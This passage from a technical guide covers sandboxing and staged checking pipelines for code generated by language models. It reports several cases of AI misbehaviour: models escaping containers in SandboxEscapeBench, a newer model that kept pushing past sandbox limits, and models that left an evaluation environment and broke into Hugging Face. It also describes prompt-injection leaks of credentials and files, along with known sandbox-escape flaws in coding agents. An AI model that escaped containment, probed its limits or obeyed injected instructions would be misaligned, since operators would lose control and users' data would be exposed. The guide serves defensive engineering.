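Some programs evaluate code but fix the possible pieces in advance. If there are only a few strings, the pipeline can check them all. Even unlimited combinations can be manageable if the program builds its code from quoted syntax trees instead of text. *Information Flow Analysis for a Dynamically Typed Functional Language with Staged Metaprogramming* (2013) presents an analysis for a small language that builds code this way. Every quoted piece appears in the original program text, so the analyser has a finite amount to examine and always finishes. The analysis has a soundness proof checked with the proof checker Coq. The language is much simpler than JavaScript, and the method doesn't apply to code that arrives as a string.

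The table compares programs without runtime evaluation, programs that evaluate a known set of strings, and programs that evaluate arbitrary data. "Known" means the pipeline has the full list of strings or, as the previous section described, a sound estimate of it.

| Stage | No `eval` | `eval` of a known set of strings | `eval` of arbitrary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing and expansion | Loses nothing, since the tree contains all the code | Loses nothing if the pipeline parses every string as well | Loses all the evaluated code and keeps only the call to `eval` |
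| Allowlist | Loses nothing | Loses nothing if it checks every string | Loses control over constructs in the new code, so it must refuse the call |
| Pattern and taint scanning | Loses only what its rules already miss | Also loses data flows between strings, unless it scans them together | Loses the new code, though it can still report that untrusted data reaches `eval` |
| Sound static analysis | Loses some precision, which causes false alarms | Loses more precision, because it must combine the effects of every string | Loses almost every conclusion about what happens after the call |
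| Proof or strict format | Loses nothing within the stated property | Loses nothing if every string passes the same verifier | Loses the guarantee, unless new code passes the verifier before it runs |
| Residual check or evaluation hook | Has no strings to check | Loses nothing, but repeats work that the pipeline could do earlier | Loses early refusal, and misses code that bypasses the hook |
| Evaluation with limited capabilities | Loses nothing, but doesn't limit time or memory | The same | The same, since the limits don't depend on the text |
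| Operating-system sandbox | Loses nothing, but can't judge whether a permitted action is the right one | The same | The same, although more of the program's actions may now come from an attacker |

Program E belongs in the first column because it never calls `eval`. The static stages cover all its code, but they must allow for every order in which the file could call its operations, so a large embedded interpreter with powerful operations can be as hard to approve as a program in the last column.

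Program C, as the model wrote it, belongs in the last column because anyone who can edit `sales.csv` can choose the strings it runs as code. The allowlist for the sales task blocks it. If an operator added `eval` to that list, none of the other static stages could show that the program is safe for every file.

The operator can move program C into the middle column by making a read-only copy of `sales.csv`, checking every cell in it, and letting the program open only that copy. The approval then covers only that copy.

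If program C has to run on files that nobody has checked, its safety depends on the checks in the last three rows. If a cell tries to write a log, a residual check rejects the text, limited capabilities give it no way to open a file, and a sandbox blocks the request. Limiting capabilities or blocking requests won't stop a cell containing `9**9**9`, which needs no capability and makes no request. Program C's residual check rejects it because powers aren't on its list of allowed operations. Without that check, only a time or memory limit will stop it.

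## Running the program in a sandbox

How well a sandbox confines a program, including any code that `eval` creates, depends partly on how hard the sandbox is to escape. It depends just as much on what the operator lets the program access, such as a folder, a password or a connection to a package server.

### Where the boundary lies

A program reaches files and the network through the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, and each request to the kernel is a *system call*. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxing coding agents on Macs, sorts sandboxes by where their boundary lies, for example inside a language's runtime or around a process that uses the host's kernel. These are the main kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest:

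| Kind | What the program shares with the host | What must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language-level, such as Monty | The process and its memory | The interpreter and everything the host passes in |
| WebAssembly | The process, though the program has its own block of memory | The validator, compiler, runtime and host functions |
| System-call filter | The kernel | The filter's rules and the kernel code behind each permitted call |
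| Container | The kernel | The kernel, the container software and its settings |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | The host's kernel, but only through a second kernel | The second kernel and the parts of the host's kernel it uses |
| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | The hardware | The hypervisor, its virtual devices and the processor |

The order can change with the settings. A WebAssembly module with no host functions may be better confined than a container with careless permissions.

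Language-level isolation starts fastest, in about a millisecond for Monty, but a single memory error in the interpreter can expose the whole process. WebAssembly adds a validator and separate memory. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues, 2025) timed Wasmtime, a common WebAssembly runtime. Wasmtime took 5.6 milliseconds to prepare a function that only returns its input, but 188 milliseconds for one that filters images, because it had to compile an image library first. Saving the compiled code avoids most of that delay, which suits generated Python because the WebAssembly module is the same interpreter every time. The image function then took 149 milliseconds to run, compared with 101 in a small virtual machine.

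With system-call filters, the program runs on the host's kernel, which refuses some of its requests. On Linux, seccomp blocks selected system calls and Landlock limits which paths a process can use. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes adding an operating-system sandbox to Claude Code, which originally asked users to approve its writes, commands and network access. Users approved about 93 per cent of these prompts, which made them a weak check. The sandbox lets the agent read files, confines its writes to the workspace and blocks the network by default. It reduced the number of prompts by 84 per cent.

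A container gives a process its own view of the files, network and other processes, and limits its use of resources. As *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) points out, the process still runs directly on the host's kernel, so a container isolates it less strongly than a virtual machine would. Khan (2026), in *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, found that Docker took 568 milliseconds to start a small container on a cloud machine with a solid-state disk. Creating the separate views took only 8 milliseconds of that, so leaving them out would save almost no time. Containers also use little memory. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports about 50 MB for an idle container and 200 MB at peak.

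gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) explains that this kernel handles the container's system calls but relies on the host's operating system itself, so the isolation is weaker than full virtualisation. It also lacks some system calls, and programs that need them fail. Anthropic uses gVisor to run the code that Claude writes on claude.ai.

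A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud functions, includes only the virtual devices that a short program needs, such as a disk and a network card, so there is less code for an attacker to exploit.

Virtual machines also protect programs better from slowdowns caused by other programs on the same machine. In *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), programs in ordinary containers and in gVisor slowed down when others used a lot of memory, because they all competed for the same locks in the host's kernel. Programs in Firecracker kept a steady speed after start-up. On a busy machine, such a slowdown could push a harmless program past the sales policy's two-second limit.

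### What start-up really costs

Published start-up times for the same sandbox vary enormously. Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026), in *Nanvix*, timed a small web server from launch to its first reply. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper on a rival system called Edera, and Fiasco's team used other set-ups. The times are in milliseconds:

| | Segarra and colleagues | *Goldilocks Isolation* | Fiasco and colleagues |
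|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3 | – | – |
| WebAssembly | – | – | 6 to 188 |
| Docker container | – | 570 | – |
| gVisor | 161 | 680 | – |
| Firecracker from scratch | 1,055 | 2,422 | 94 to 96 |
| Firecracker, prepared in advance | 69 | – | 30 to 31 |

The slowest time for starting Firecracker from scratch was about 26 times the fastest. Much of the gap probably comes from what boots inside the virtual machine. Segarra's team booted Linux and set up a network, while Fiasco's team ran a program packaged with only the parts of an operating system it needs. Segarra's team also tested Hyperlight, a minimal virtual machine, which started in less than 8 milliseconds. Hardware isolation is therefore not inherently slow, and operators should time the exact set-up they plan to use.

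Start-up time is also a poor guide to running speed. Once everything was running, a round trip to the web server took 121 microseconds in an ordinary process, 240 in Firecracker and 387 in gVisor. Program A opens only one file, so the difference would hardly affect it.

For data analysis, loading packages can take longer than creating the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) imported three common Python packages (pandas, PyTorch and NLTK) one at a time from a large shared image. Each import took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds, even with the package's bytecode already compiled. Restoring a post-import snapshot of memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Their system keeps 33 such snapshots and picks the best one for each program. Across 1,535 test programs, all run in gVisor, it reduced the average wait from about 4.9 seconds to 0.8.

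Segarra and colleagues warn that a snapshot shared between customers must not contain any customer's code or anything influenced by it, and that the system must renew its source of randomness after each restore. Otherwise two sandboxes could generate the same secret key. Sivaraman and colleagues note that some packages modify other packages when Python imports them. If a snapshot was taken after such an import, a program restored from it runs with the modified versions even if it never imports the package responsible, so it may not behave as the checker predicted.

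### How well containers hold against models

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, tested whether models can break out of containers. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks across three layers: four on the software that manages groups of containers, eight on the container software and its settings, and six on the host's kernel. The researchers planted a known weakness in each task. The model gets a command line inside the container and has to read a file outside it. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined.

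In the first round, published in March 2026, the large models reliably escaped the sandbox by exploiting common configuration mistakes. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts on tasks of medium difficulty. No model solved any task in the two hardest difficulty levels, which included kernel flaws. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

That result was out of date within two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, solved every task at least once in five attempts. It could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.5 million in the first round, so the higher limit may explain part of the improvement. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the model's exploit had crashed it.

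Every task in the benchmark has a weakness to find, nobody is monitoring, and the model knows that escape is the goal, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model would escape from a patched and carefully configured container. But real configurations contain mistakes too. While developing the tasks, Marchand and colleagues discovered that models had found four unintended ways out of the benchmark's own setup, two of them through default login details on the surrounding virtual machine.

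Experience with older models is also a poor guide. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its earlier models would stop when they reached a sandbox's limits, while a newer one often kept trying. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which Marchand and colleagues cite, recommends at least a hypervisor with a container inside it. This is sensible for any program that an attacker or a capable model might have influenced. A container alone is adequate only if the operator could tolerate an escape.

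### Limits on what the program can use

Even the strongest virtual machine gives little protection if the operator connects it to the internet and stores passwords in it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends explicit limits on files, the network, environment variables and credentials, and adds that a sandbox works only if it controls every relevant effect.

**Files.** The program should get only the files it needs, read-only wherever possible. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, offers folders in three modes: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The third mode prevents some accidents, but a program that can write to a file may still be able to destroy its contents by overwriting them. The sandbox must also follow links before it checks a path, because a link inside a permitted folder can point outside that folder.

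**Network.** The safest setting is no network access. If the program needs access, the rules should be somewhere it can't change them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a gVisor deployment in which agents can rewrite almost any file in their sandbox, including the system libraries. Its designers therefore trust nothing inside the sandbox and enforce the network rules in an outside proxy and in Kubernetes, the software that manages the containers.

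A program can't leak credentials that are kept out of its sandbox. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among ordinary instructions, one to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The prompt came from a trusted user, so only limits on file and network access would have prevented the leak.

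If a task needs a password, a supervisor outside the sandbox can add it to approved requests. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another, with hardware protecting both from the host. The supervisor checks every file or network request against the permitted paths and addresses, adds any credentials and keeps a log. An agent that takes over its own machine still can't read the credentials or edit the log. On a development board that approximates the intended hardware, the design lost less than 15 per cent of file performance but at least half of network throughput. The agent can still misuse a credential through approved requests, so each credential should carry as few rights as possible.

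Limits on processor use are approximate. When Khan set Docker to allow half a processor, containers on the cloud machine with the solid-state disk used an average of 60.5 per cent of one. On a Mac they averaged 71.6 per cent, with peaks of up to 247 per cent. A processor limit also won't stop a program that sleeps for an hour, so the sandbox needs a separate limit on elapsed time.

Any output that leaves the sandbox, including error messages and logs, can carry data out. The operator should limit the output's size and check its format outside the sandbox.

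### The sales policy as a configuration

This command runs a program under the sales policy, using Docker with gVisor, which Docker knows as `runsc`:

```
docker run --rm --name job81 \
  --runtime=runsc \
  --network=none \
  --read-only \
  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/81/sales.csv,dst=/work/sales.csv,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/81/program.py,dst=/work/program.py,readonly \
  --workdir=/work \
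  --user=65534 --cap-drop=ALL --security-opt=no-new-privileges \
  --memory=256m --memory-swap=256m --cpus=1 --pids-limit=128 \
  --log-driver=none \
  python-sandbox python -I program.py
```

The image, `python-sandbox`, contains Python and no data. The two `--mount` lines add copies of the sales file and the checked program. The pipeline has added a last line to the program to print `result`. The `--user` line removes administrator rights. Setting both memory limits to the same value stops the program from using disk space as extra memory. The process limit stops it from endlessly starting copies of itself. The command does not pass in any passwords or environment variables from the host.

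A supervisor outside the container has to enforce the policy's time and output limits. Docker has no setting for a two-second deadline, so the supervisor has to stop the container when the time is up. It should start the clock when Python starts, because Docker's start-up could otherwise use more than a quarter of the time. The supervisor also reads at most 64 characters of output and accepts only a single ordinary number. With Docker's log turned off, a program that prints forever can't fill the host's disk.

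A standard floating-point number has 64 bits, so even one number can carry eight characters of text. That is harmless if the total goes only to a user who already has the file, but not if it goes to somebody else. Error messages can carry more. When `float` fails to convert a cell, Python quotes the cell in the error message, and the cell could contain instructions planted for the model. If the pipeline sends errors back to the model for repair, it should send only the error type and line number.

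Under this configuration, program A returns its total. Program B fails when it tries to open its log. Program C works on ordinary cells, but a cell that tries to write to the work folder gets an error, and a cell containing `9**9**9` runs until it reaches a limit.

The operator should test these settings from inside the sandbox, with small programs that try to write a file, open a connection, use 300 MB and run for three seconds. Some container systems leave small temporary folders in memory writable even in read-only mode, which the file-writing test would reveal. OpenAI reported that a misconfiguration gave models internet access in an outside company's tests, although the models had been told they had none. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the same kind of mistake in another company's test environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to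 verify the configuration before every evaluation, and admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

### Every permitted service is part of the boundary

In July 2026, researchers showed that Claude Cowork could escape its virtual machine on a Mac by exploiting a Linux kernel flaw, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. The same month, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed, the models that broke into Hugging Face had first left their evaluation environment through the package service they were allowed to use.

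A package service has its own flaws and its own network access. A sandboxed program that takes control of the service gains that access, even if the sandbox is otherwise well isolated. The service is therefore part of the trusted base, as is any folder the sandbox shares with the host. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new network controls that should prevent a single compromised service from providing access to the internet or to other internal systems.

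An attacker can also misuse a permitted service that is working as designed. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its network rules allowed that address. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on its list. Anthropic now treats each permitted address as a "capability grant", which covers everything a program can do there. The proxy now also checks that each request carries the token issued to the virtual machine that sent it.

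Anthropic found gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor dependable, but the proxy it had written itself failed. This is one company's experience, but it is plausible because specialists have attacked and repaired the standard tools for years. An operator should review the custom parts most closely, or do without them. For example, the program needs no package service if the sandbox image already contains the approved packages.

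### Rating a sandbox

Products with very different protections all call themselves sandboxes. georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, scores them separately on seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over destructive actions, and logging. Each layer gets a score for how finely the operator can adjust it, from 0 to 3, and one for strength:

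| Strength | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No protection |
| 1 | The program can simply ignore the rule |
| 2 | Software enforces the rule |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it and the program can't undo it |
| 4 | The forbidden resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox |

The sales configuration would score 4 for network because it has no outside connection. E2B, a commercial service built on Firecracker, scores 4 for isolation but 1 for credentials because programs can read them freely, a weakness that an average score would hide. georgebuilds considers a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable passwords the most common set-up, and says it gives a false sense of security.

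The taxonomy rates a combination of products by taking the higher score at each layer. This is optimistic because if a tool that protects credentials runs inside the sandbox it is supposed to guard, a program that takes over the sandbox may also take over the tool.

The scores are fairly weak evidence. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, praises the scale but notes that nearly all its scores come from documentation rather than hands-on tests. It adds that the scale doesn't cover what happens after an escape or how quickly an alarm reaches a person. The author also tried to score OpenAI's test environment from public statements, but found too little information on several layers. Willison (2026), a blogger who often reviews such tools, complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly enough to show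 how far to trust them. Operators can use the scale as a list of questions for suppliers, but they still have to test the answers.

### Containment and trial runs

People use sandboxes for two purposes. Containment restricts the program while it does its real work. A trial run tests the program on copies of the data, or with imitation services, to find out what it does before it gets wider permissions. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) similarly distinguishes the claim that a program is isolated, which mechanisms such as permissions can support, from other claims about the program, which need further evidence.

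A trial shows only the paths that the program took. Suppose program A ended with these lines:

```python
import datetime

if datetime.date.today().day == 1:
    with open("monthly.txt", "w") as f:
        f.write(str(result))
```

A trial on any day but the first of the month would find nothing wrong. Even repeated trials can miss a rare fault. If a program misbehaves on one input in a thousand, 100 trials on randomly chosen inputs will all look clean about 90 per cent of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). Program D is similar, because it is dangerous only when a region's name contains certain punctuation.

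Code can also behave differently in a trial than in the real run because its surroundings differ. A mock payment service may never return an error, so the trial never reaches the code that handles errors. A hostile program can check for signs that it is in a trial and avoid doing harm until those signs are gone. A trial that reveals no problems is therefore a poor reason to remove the sandbox for the real run.

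A trial run is most useful when the operator can keep its result. Suppose a program is meant to tidy a folder of 10,000 files. The pipeline can run the program on a copy of the folder, show the user which files it changed or deleted, and then apply exactly those changes to the original, if the original hasn't changed in the meantime. The program doesn't run a second time, so it can't behave differently on the original.

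Saving and restoring an agent's state used to be slow because it meant copying everything. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes DeltaBox, which does both in a few milliseconds by storing only what has changed. Another design in the survey groups actions into units that the system can reverse, and in its own evaluation it rolled back every one. But a rollback restores only what the system saved, so it can't recall an email or retrieve a file that has already left the machine.

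### What a sandbox cannot judge

A sandbox can't determine whether a permitted action is the right one. If a program may send email to customers, the sandbox can limit it to 50 messages and to addresses on a list, but it can't detect that a message quotes the wrong price. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the agent's whole machine, but they exclude the misuse of authorised services and the correctness of an agent's output from their guarantees.

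Tighter limits reduce the harm that permitted actions can do. A program with a read-only database account can't delete records, and if the account can read only one table, the program can't reveal the others. But the program must keep the permissions its task needs, and it can misuse those too.

Wrong answers are even harder to detect, because they may involve no unusual action. If program A added up the wrong column, for example, the sandbox's log would look the same as for a correct run. To catch the mistake, somebody has to check the answer against what the user asked for, for instance by adding up a few rows by hand.

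## How a staged pipeline is bypassed and how the gaps are closed

A pipeline can fail even when every stage works correctly, because each stage relies on assumptions about the others. Code that runs during preparation, code built from data, and flaws in the sandbox are weaknesses of particular stages. The gaps in this table lie between stages:

| Gap | Assumption that breaks | Design rule |
|---|---|---|
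| The checker and the interpreter read the text differently | The program that runs is the one the checker parsed | Use one parser |
| Something changes after the check | The approved contents are still in place | Store content hashes and make inputs read-only |
| A permitted command starts other programs | A command's name determines its effects | Grant permission by effect |
| Harmless steps add up to a violation | A sequence of harmless steps is harmless | Check the accumulated state |
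| A program outside the sandbox runs what the sandbox wrote | Files from the sandbox are only data | Treat all sandbox output as untrusted |

### Two readings of the same text

Python 3's `input` function returns what the user types as text, but Python 2's evaluates it as code. An allowlist written for Python 3 can safely permit `input`, but the same list permits runtime evaluation if the machine's `python` command still starts Python 2.

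Unusual characters can also cause a mismatch. Python converts some of them to ordinary letters when they appear in names, so a name that begins with the single character "ﬁ" refers to the same variable as one spelled with a separate f and i. A text search treats these as two names. A check on Python's syntax tree avoids the problem because the tree contains the converted name.

Shell commands are harder to check because of their quoting and expansion rules. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GitHub Copilot CLI Dangerous Shell Expansion Patterns Enable Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw in a terminal coding agent. The agent could run commands it classified as read-only immediately, but needed the user's approval for commands that could write. Bash can run a second command while expanding a variable in the first one's arguments. The check did not detect this second command, so it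 classified the whole command as read-only.

Version 0.0.423 fixed the flaw in three ways. The checker now looks for the dangerous forms of expansion and no longer rates commands that contain them as read-only. The part of the agent that runs commands also blocks these forms, even for users who have turned approvals off, and the model is instructed to refuse them. The block is the most useful of the three because it doesn't depend on the user or the model, but it is still a denylist, so it stops only the forms it lists.

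A file-system link can also make a path lead somewhere other than where it appears to. Cursor, an AI code editor, checked where each path led before writing to it. According to Rapid7, when versions before 3.0 couldn't determine this, they wrote to the original path without approval. If a check can't finish, the pipeline should refuse the action.

A mismatch usually shows up as a log entry that contradicts the checker's result, such as a file written by a command the checker had classed as read-only. To test for a mismatch, an operator can allow a small program that prints the arguments it receives, then send it an argument containing a space, an apostrophe and an accented letter. The printed list should match the checker's list exactly.

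This gap disappears if the pipeline runs the same syntax tree it checked or, for a command, the same list of words, because nothing parses the text again. If the pipeline must use a shell, allowing only fixed words narrows the gap.

### A file that changes after approval

Suppose a user approves `report.py`, which prints "Monthly total", and the pipeline adds the file's name to a list of approved files. A colleague then edits the file to print "Weekly total". The next time the pipeline runs `report.py`, the name is still on the list, so the new version runs without approval. This edit is harmless, but any other edit would have run too.

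Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. The pipeline can catch the change by storing a *hash* with the approval. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and for practical purposes any edit changes it.

```python
from hashlib import sha256
from pathlib import Path

approved = {}

def approve(name):
    data = Path(name).read_bytes()
    check(data)                      # raises an error if the policy forbids it
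    approved[name] = sha256(data).hexdigest()

def run(name):
    data = Path(name).read_bytes()
    if sha256(data).hexdigest() != approved.get(name):
        raise PermissionError("not approved, or changed since approval")
    run_in_sandbox(data)             # passes on these bytes, not the filename
```

The two kinds of approval differ only after the edit:

| Event | Approval by name | Approval by hash |
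|---|---|---|
| User approves the monthly version | Stores `report.py` | Stores `report.py` and its hash |
| Pipeline runs it | Prints "Monthly total" | Prints "Monthly total" |
| Colleague edits the file | No effect | No effect |
| Pipeline runs it again | Prints "Weekly total" | Refuses until someone approves the new version |

If files are approved by name, a change made to one after approval would leave no sign in the pipeline's log. Approval by hash would reveal the change as a mismatch at run time. The operator can test this by making a harmless edit to each file the program depends on. The program must not be able to write to the list of approvals, or it could replace the stored hash with a new one.

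The last line of `run` gives Python the bytes rather than the filename. If it gave the filename, Python would read the file again, and someone could change it just after the hash check. A bug report from Red Hat describes this flaw in sudo, a Unix tool that runs approved commands with administrator rights. Sudo checked a command's hash, asked for the user's password, and then separately told the system to run the file, so an attacker could have several seconds to replace it.

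On systems that support it, sudo now runs the same open file that it hashed. Replacing the file under its old name no longer bypasses the check, but someone with permission to write to the file can still edit its contents afterward, as the sudo manual hosted by Arch Linux warns. If a program is too large to hold in memory, a pipeline can prevent such edits by copying it to a place where only the supervisor can write.

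### What the hash has to cover

A program's behaviour also depends on its configuration and libraries. Cursor, for example, uses a file that tells it which commands to run to start its outside tools. Once a user had approved a harmless command, someone with write access to the shared project could replace it, and Cursor would run the new one without asking again. The CVE Program's public catalogue of software flaws lists this as *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025). Version 1.3 fixed it.

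Codex avoids this problem for its *hooks*, which are commands that a coding agent runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex stores a hash of each hook's definition when the user approves it, and skips new or changed hooks until the user has reviewed them. Hooks that a company's administrators install don't need this review. But Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) points out that the hash doesn't cover the scripts a definition refers to. If the definition is "run `tidy.py`", someone can rewrite `tidy.py` without changing the hash.

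An approval should therefore include a hash for everything that could change the verdict, such as the policy, the program, its scripts and its libraries. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* similarly recommends checking libraries as well as the main program, and checking an open file instead of its path. Someone could also build a different image under the name `python-sandbox`, which the Docker command for the sales task uses, but Docker can identify an image by its hash instead. The command's `readonly` setting stops the program from changing its files, but other programs on the host can still change them.

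Data needs a hash only if the approval depends on it, as it would if the pipeline approved program C by checking every cell.

A pipeline can eliminate this gap for anything it can copy and protect from changes, but it can't stop the outside world from changing. For example, an agent might find a free hour in a calendar that somebody else takes before the agent books it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 agent tasks and judged that 56 were open to this kind of change. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans fixed only 2 of the 55 vulnerable plans their agent produced. Combining the tool calls for checking and acting into one worked better, cutting the average delay between the two steps from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in one test environment.

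A shorter delay makes interference less likely, but 0.07 seconds is still long enough for another program to take the slot. The gap closes completely only if the calendar service checks and books in one operation, such as "book three o'clock if it is still free". The operator can test this by using a second account to take the slot after the agent has checked it, at which point the agent's booking should fail.

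### Permitted commands that start other programs

Many ordinary commands, including text editors, test runners and build tools, can start other programs, so it is hard to tell from a command's name what will happen when it runs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes ShellSieve, a tool that has a language model suggest ways around a list of forbidden commands and then tries them in a sandbox. Of 1,709 such lists collected from GitHub, between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. An allowlist of commands is better, but it has the same weakness if any command on it can start one that isn't.

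The way a program starts can also determine which rules apply. Linux refuses to run `./script.sh` if the file isn't marked as executable, but `sh script.sh` works because the system starts only `sh`, which then reads the script. The Linux kernel now lets an interpreter check whether a script would be allowed to run directly, so the same rule can apply to both commands. Operators can also instruct interpreters to refuse code passed as text on the command line. Both measures work only with interpreters that support them.

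Sudo has two settings that control whether a permitted command can start other programs. One prevents it from starting any, although this works only on certain programs and systems. The other checks each new program against the same rules as the original command, which can slow down scripts that start many programs.

Permitted libraries can give code access to forbidden operations, just as `random` gives access to `os`. NVIDIA's testers used such a route to get generated code past the filter in PandasAI, a data analysis library. The maintainers released a fix for the specific problem NVIDIA had reported in July 2024, but in November NVIDIA showed them that other routes were still open.

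NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends enforcing limits in the operating system. An agent's own software can inspect a command before running it but can't control what other programs the command runs. Operating-system limits apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

*Sandboxing LLM-generated code execution*, by Blondel, Busser and Loisel, describes a pipeline at the business-planning company Pigment that divides the work this way. Text patterns reject obviously unsuitable code early so that the model can try again. The protection itself comes from a sandbox with no network access or passwords.

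OpenAI similarly describes the checks that run before Codex uses a tool as a guardrail, not a complete boundary, because Codex can often do the same work with another tool. OpenAI also warns in its documentation that if a check returns an unsupported answer, such as "ask", Codex reports an error and lets the tool call continue. An operator who expected "ask" to pause the agent would get no protection from that check.

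This gap shows up when an unlisted program runs underneath a listed one. To test for it harmlessly, the operator can permit `env`, a standard command that can start other programs, and leave `date` off the list. If `env date` prints the date, the gate is checking only the first name. The operator should then have the launched program try to write a blank file outside the permitted folder. If the sandbox blocks the write, the file policy holds despite the incomplete command list.

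Granting permission by effect closes this gap for files and network connections if the sandbox is sound. It only narrows the gap for services that act on the program's behalf. If a program is allowed to submit jobs to a build server, for example, those jobs run with the server's permissions, so the server needs its own limits.

### Violations spread over several steps

An agent often writes several programs for one task. Suppose the policy forbids sending messages after reading a private file, and the pipeline enforces it with Schneider's two-state monitor. If every program gets a new monitor, the agent can break the rule without any monitor detecting it:

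| Step | New monitor for each program | One monitor for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 reads the file and prints a total | "File read" | "File read" |
| Program 2 starts | "No file read yet" | "File read" |
| Program 2 sends the total to a supplier | Allows it | Refuses it |

Static analysis of the second program wouldn't help, because the model copied the total from the first program's output into the second, where it looks like any other number. So the supervisor has to record that this task has already used private data.

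The same applies to quantities. If each program may send 50 messages, 20 programs can send 1,000. A limit for the whole task needs a counter that keeps its total from one program to the next.

An agent can also accumulate permissions. The survey describes PORTICO, a design that gives an agent a separate permission for each part of a task and withdraws it when that part is finished. NVIDIA recommends asking the user every time an agent needs an exception to the isolation rules, because an attacker could exploit a saved approval. To keep these requests rare, it also suggests letting the agent work freely on most files in its own folder and blocking the most dangerous actions outright.

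Old sandboxes also collect passwords, scripts and private files from earlier work. Pigment destroys each sandbox after one program and keeps capacity in reserve so that a new one starts in one to two seconds. However, a new sandbox doesn't erase what the model has already read. The record of the task must also be kept outside the sandbox, or it will be lost when the sandbox is destroyed.

Watching for suspicious sequences of tool calls is a weak substitute for tracking the data. Lilienthal and Hong had a model label pairs of tools that might allow a change between check and use, then built a monitor from those labels. It caught 25 per cent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark and only 14 per cent of those their agent produced. The monitor used only the tools' descriptions, not the user's request, which probably explains much of the poor result.

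This gap may be present if a task's total effects exceed the limit for any single program, or if private data from one program appears in a later program's output. To test for it, the operator can limit the task to five messages and have two programs send three each to a test mailbox. The sixth message should fail. The operator can also put a made-up customer number in a private test file, then ask the agent to read the file with one program and send the number with another.

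A shared counter closes the gap for quantities, as long as every relevant action goes through it. Data is harder to track because the model can summarise or reword what it has read, and a search for the original text will then find nothing. A pipeline can still stop programs from leaking data by forbidding all outside communication once a task has used private data. But this rule also stops the agent from sending a report to the right person, so many operators will allow exceptions, and the rule will then only narrow the gap.

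### Programs that run what the sandbox wrote

A coding agent usually works in a folder that the user's own software also reads. The agent may be unable to run a command outside the sandbox but still able to write a file that makes another program run it. Coding tools have repeatedly had flaws of this kind:

- The CVE Program's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026) records that before version 2.5, an agent could change the settings of Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. Git could then run the agent's commands outside the sandbox without any action by the user.
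- The GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) describes a settings file that wasn't protected if it didn't exist when the agent started. Code in the sandbox could create the file, and Claude Code would run its commands with the host's permissions after a restart. Version 2.1.2 fixed this.
- The CVE Program's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* (2026) reports that Cursor also ran commands from a settings file belonging to Claude Code, without asking for separate approval. Version 3.0.0 fixed this.

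Protecting files one at a time has the same weakness as any denylist, because the next tool may read a file that nobody thought to protect. Pillar Security suggests asking whether anything outside the sandbox will later execute a file, including files that don't exist yet and files meant for other tools.

NVIDIA recommends that agents never be able to change such configuration files, even with the user's approval, and that users edit them by hand. It also recommends sandboxing the whole development environment, including hooks and helper programs, because many products isolate only the agent's shell commands.

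A stricter design gives the sandbox a copy of the project and a separate folder for results. When the program finishes, a supervisor checks the type and size of the expected files and copies out only those. It refuses links. Any file that someone intends to run goes back through the whole pipeline as a new generated program. Until then, the user's tools shouldn't open the results as a trusted project, because Datadog found that trusting a project can be enough to run its code.

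A data file can contain instructions for the program that opens it. A spreadsheet program may treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, so a CSV file that was harmless in the sandbox can cause a calculation on the user's computer. A cell containing `=1+1` is a safe way to test for this. If the spreadsheet shows 2, it is evaluating the sandbox's output as formulas, and the pipeline should mark such cells as text or reject them.

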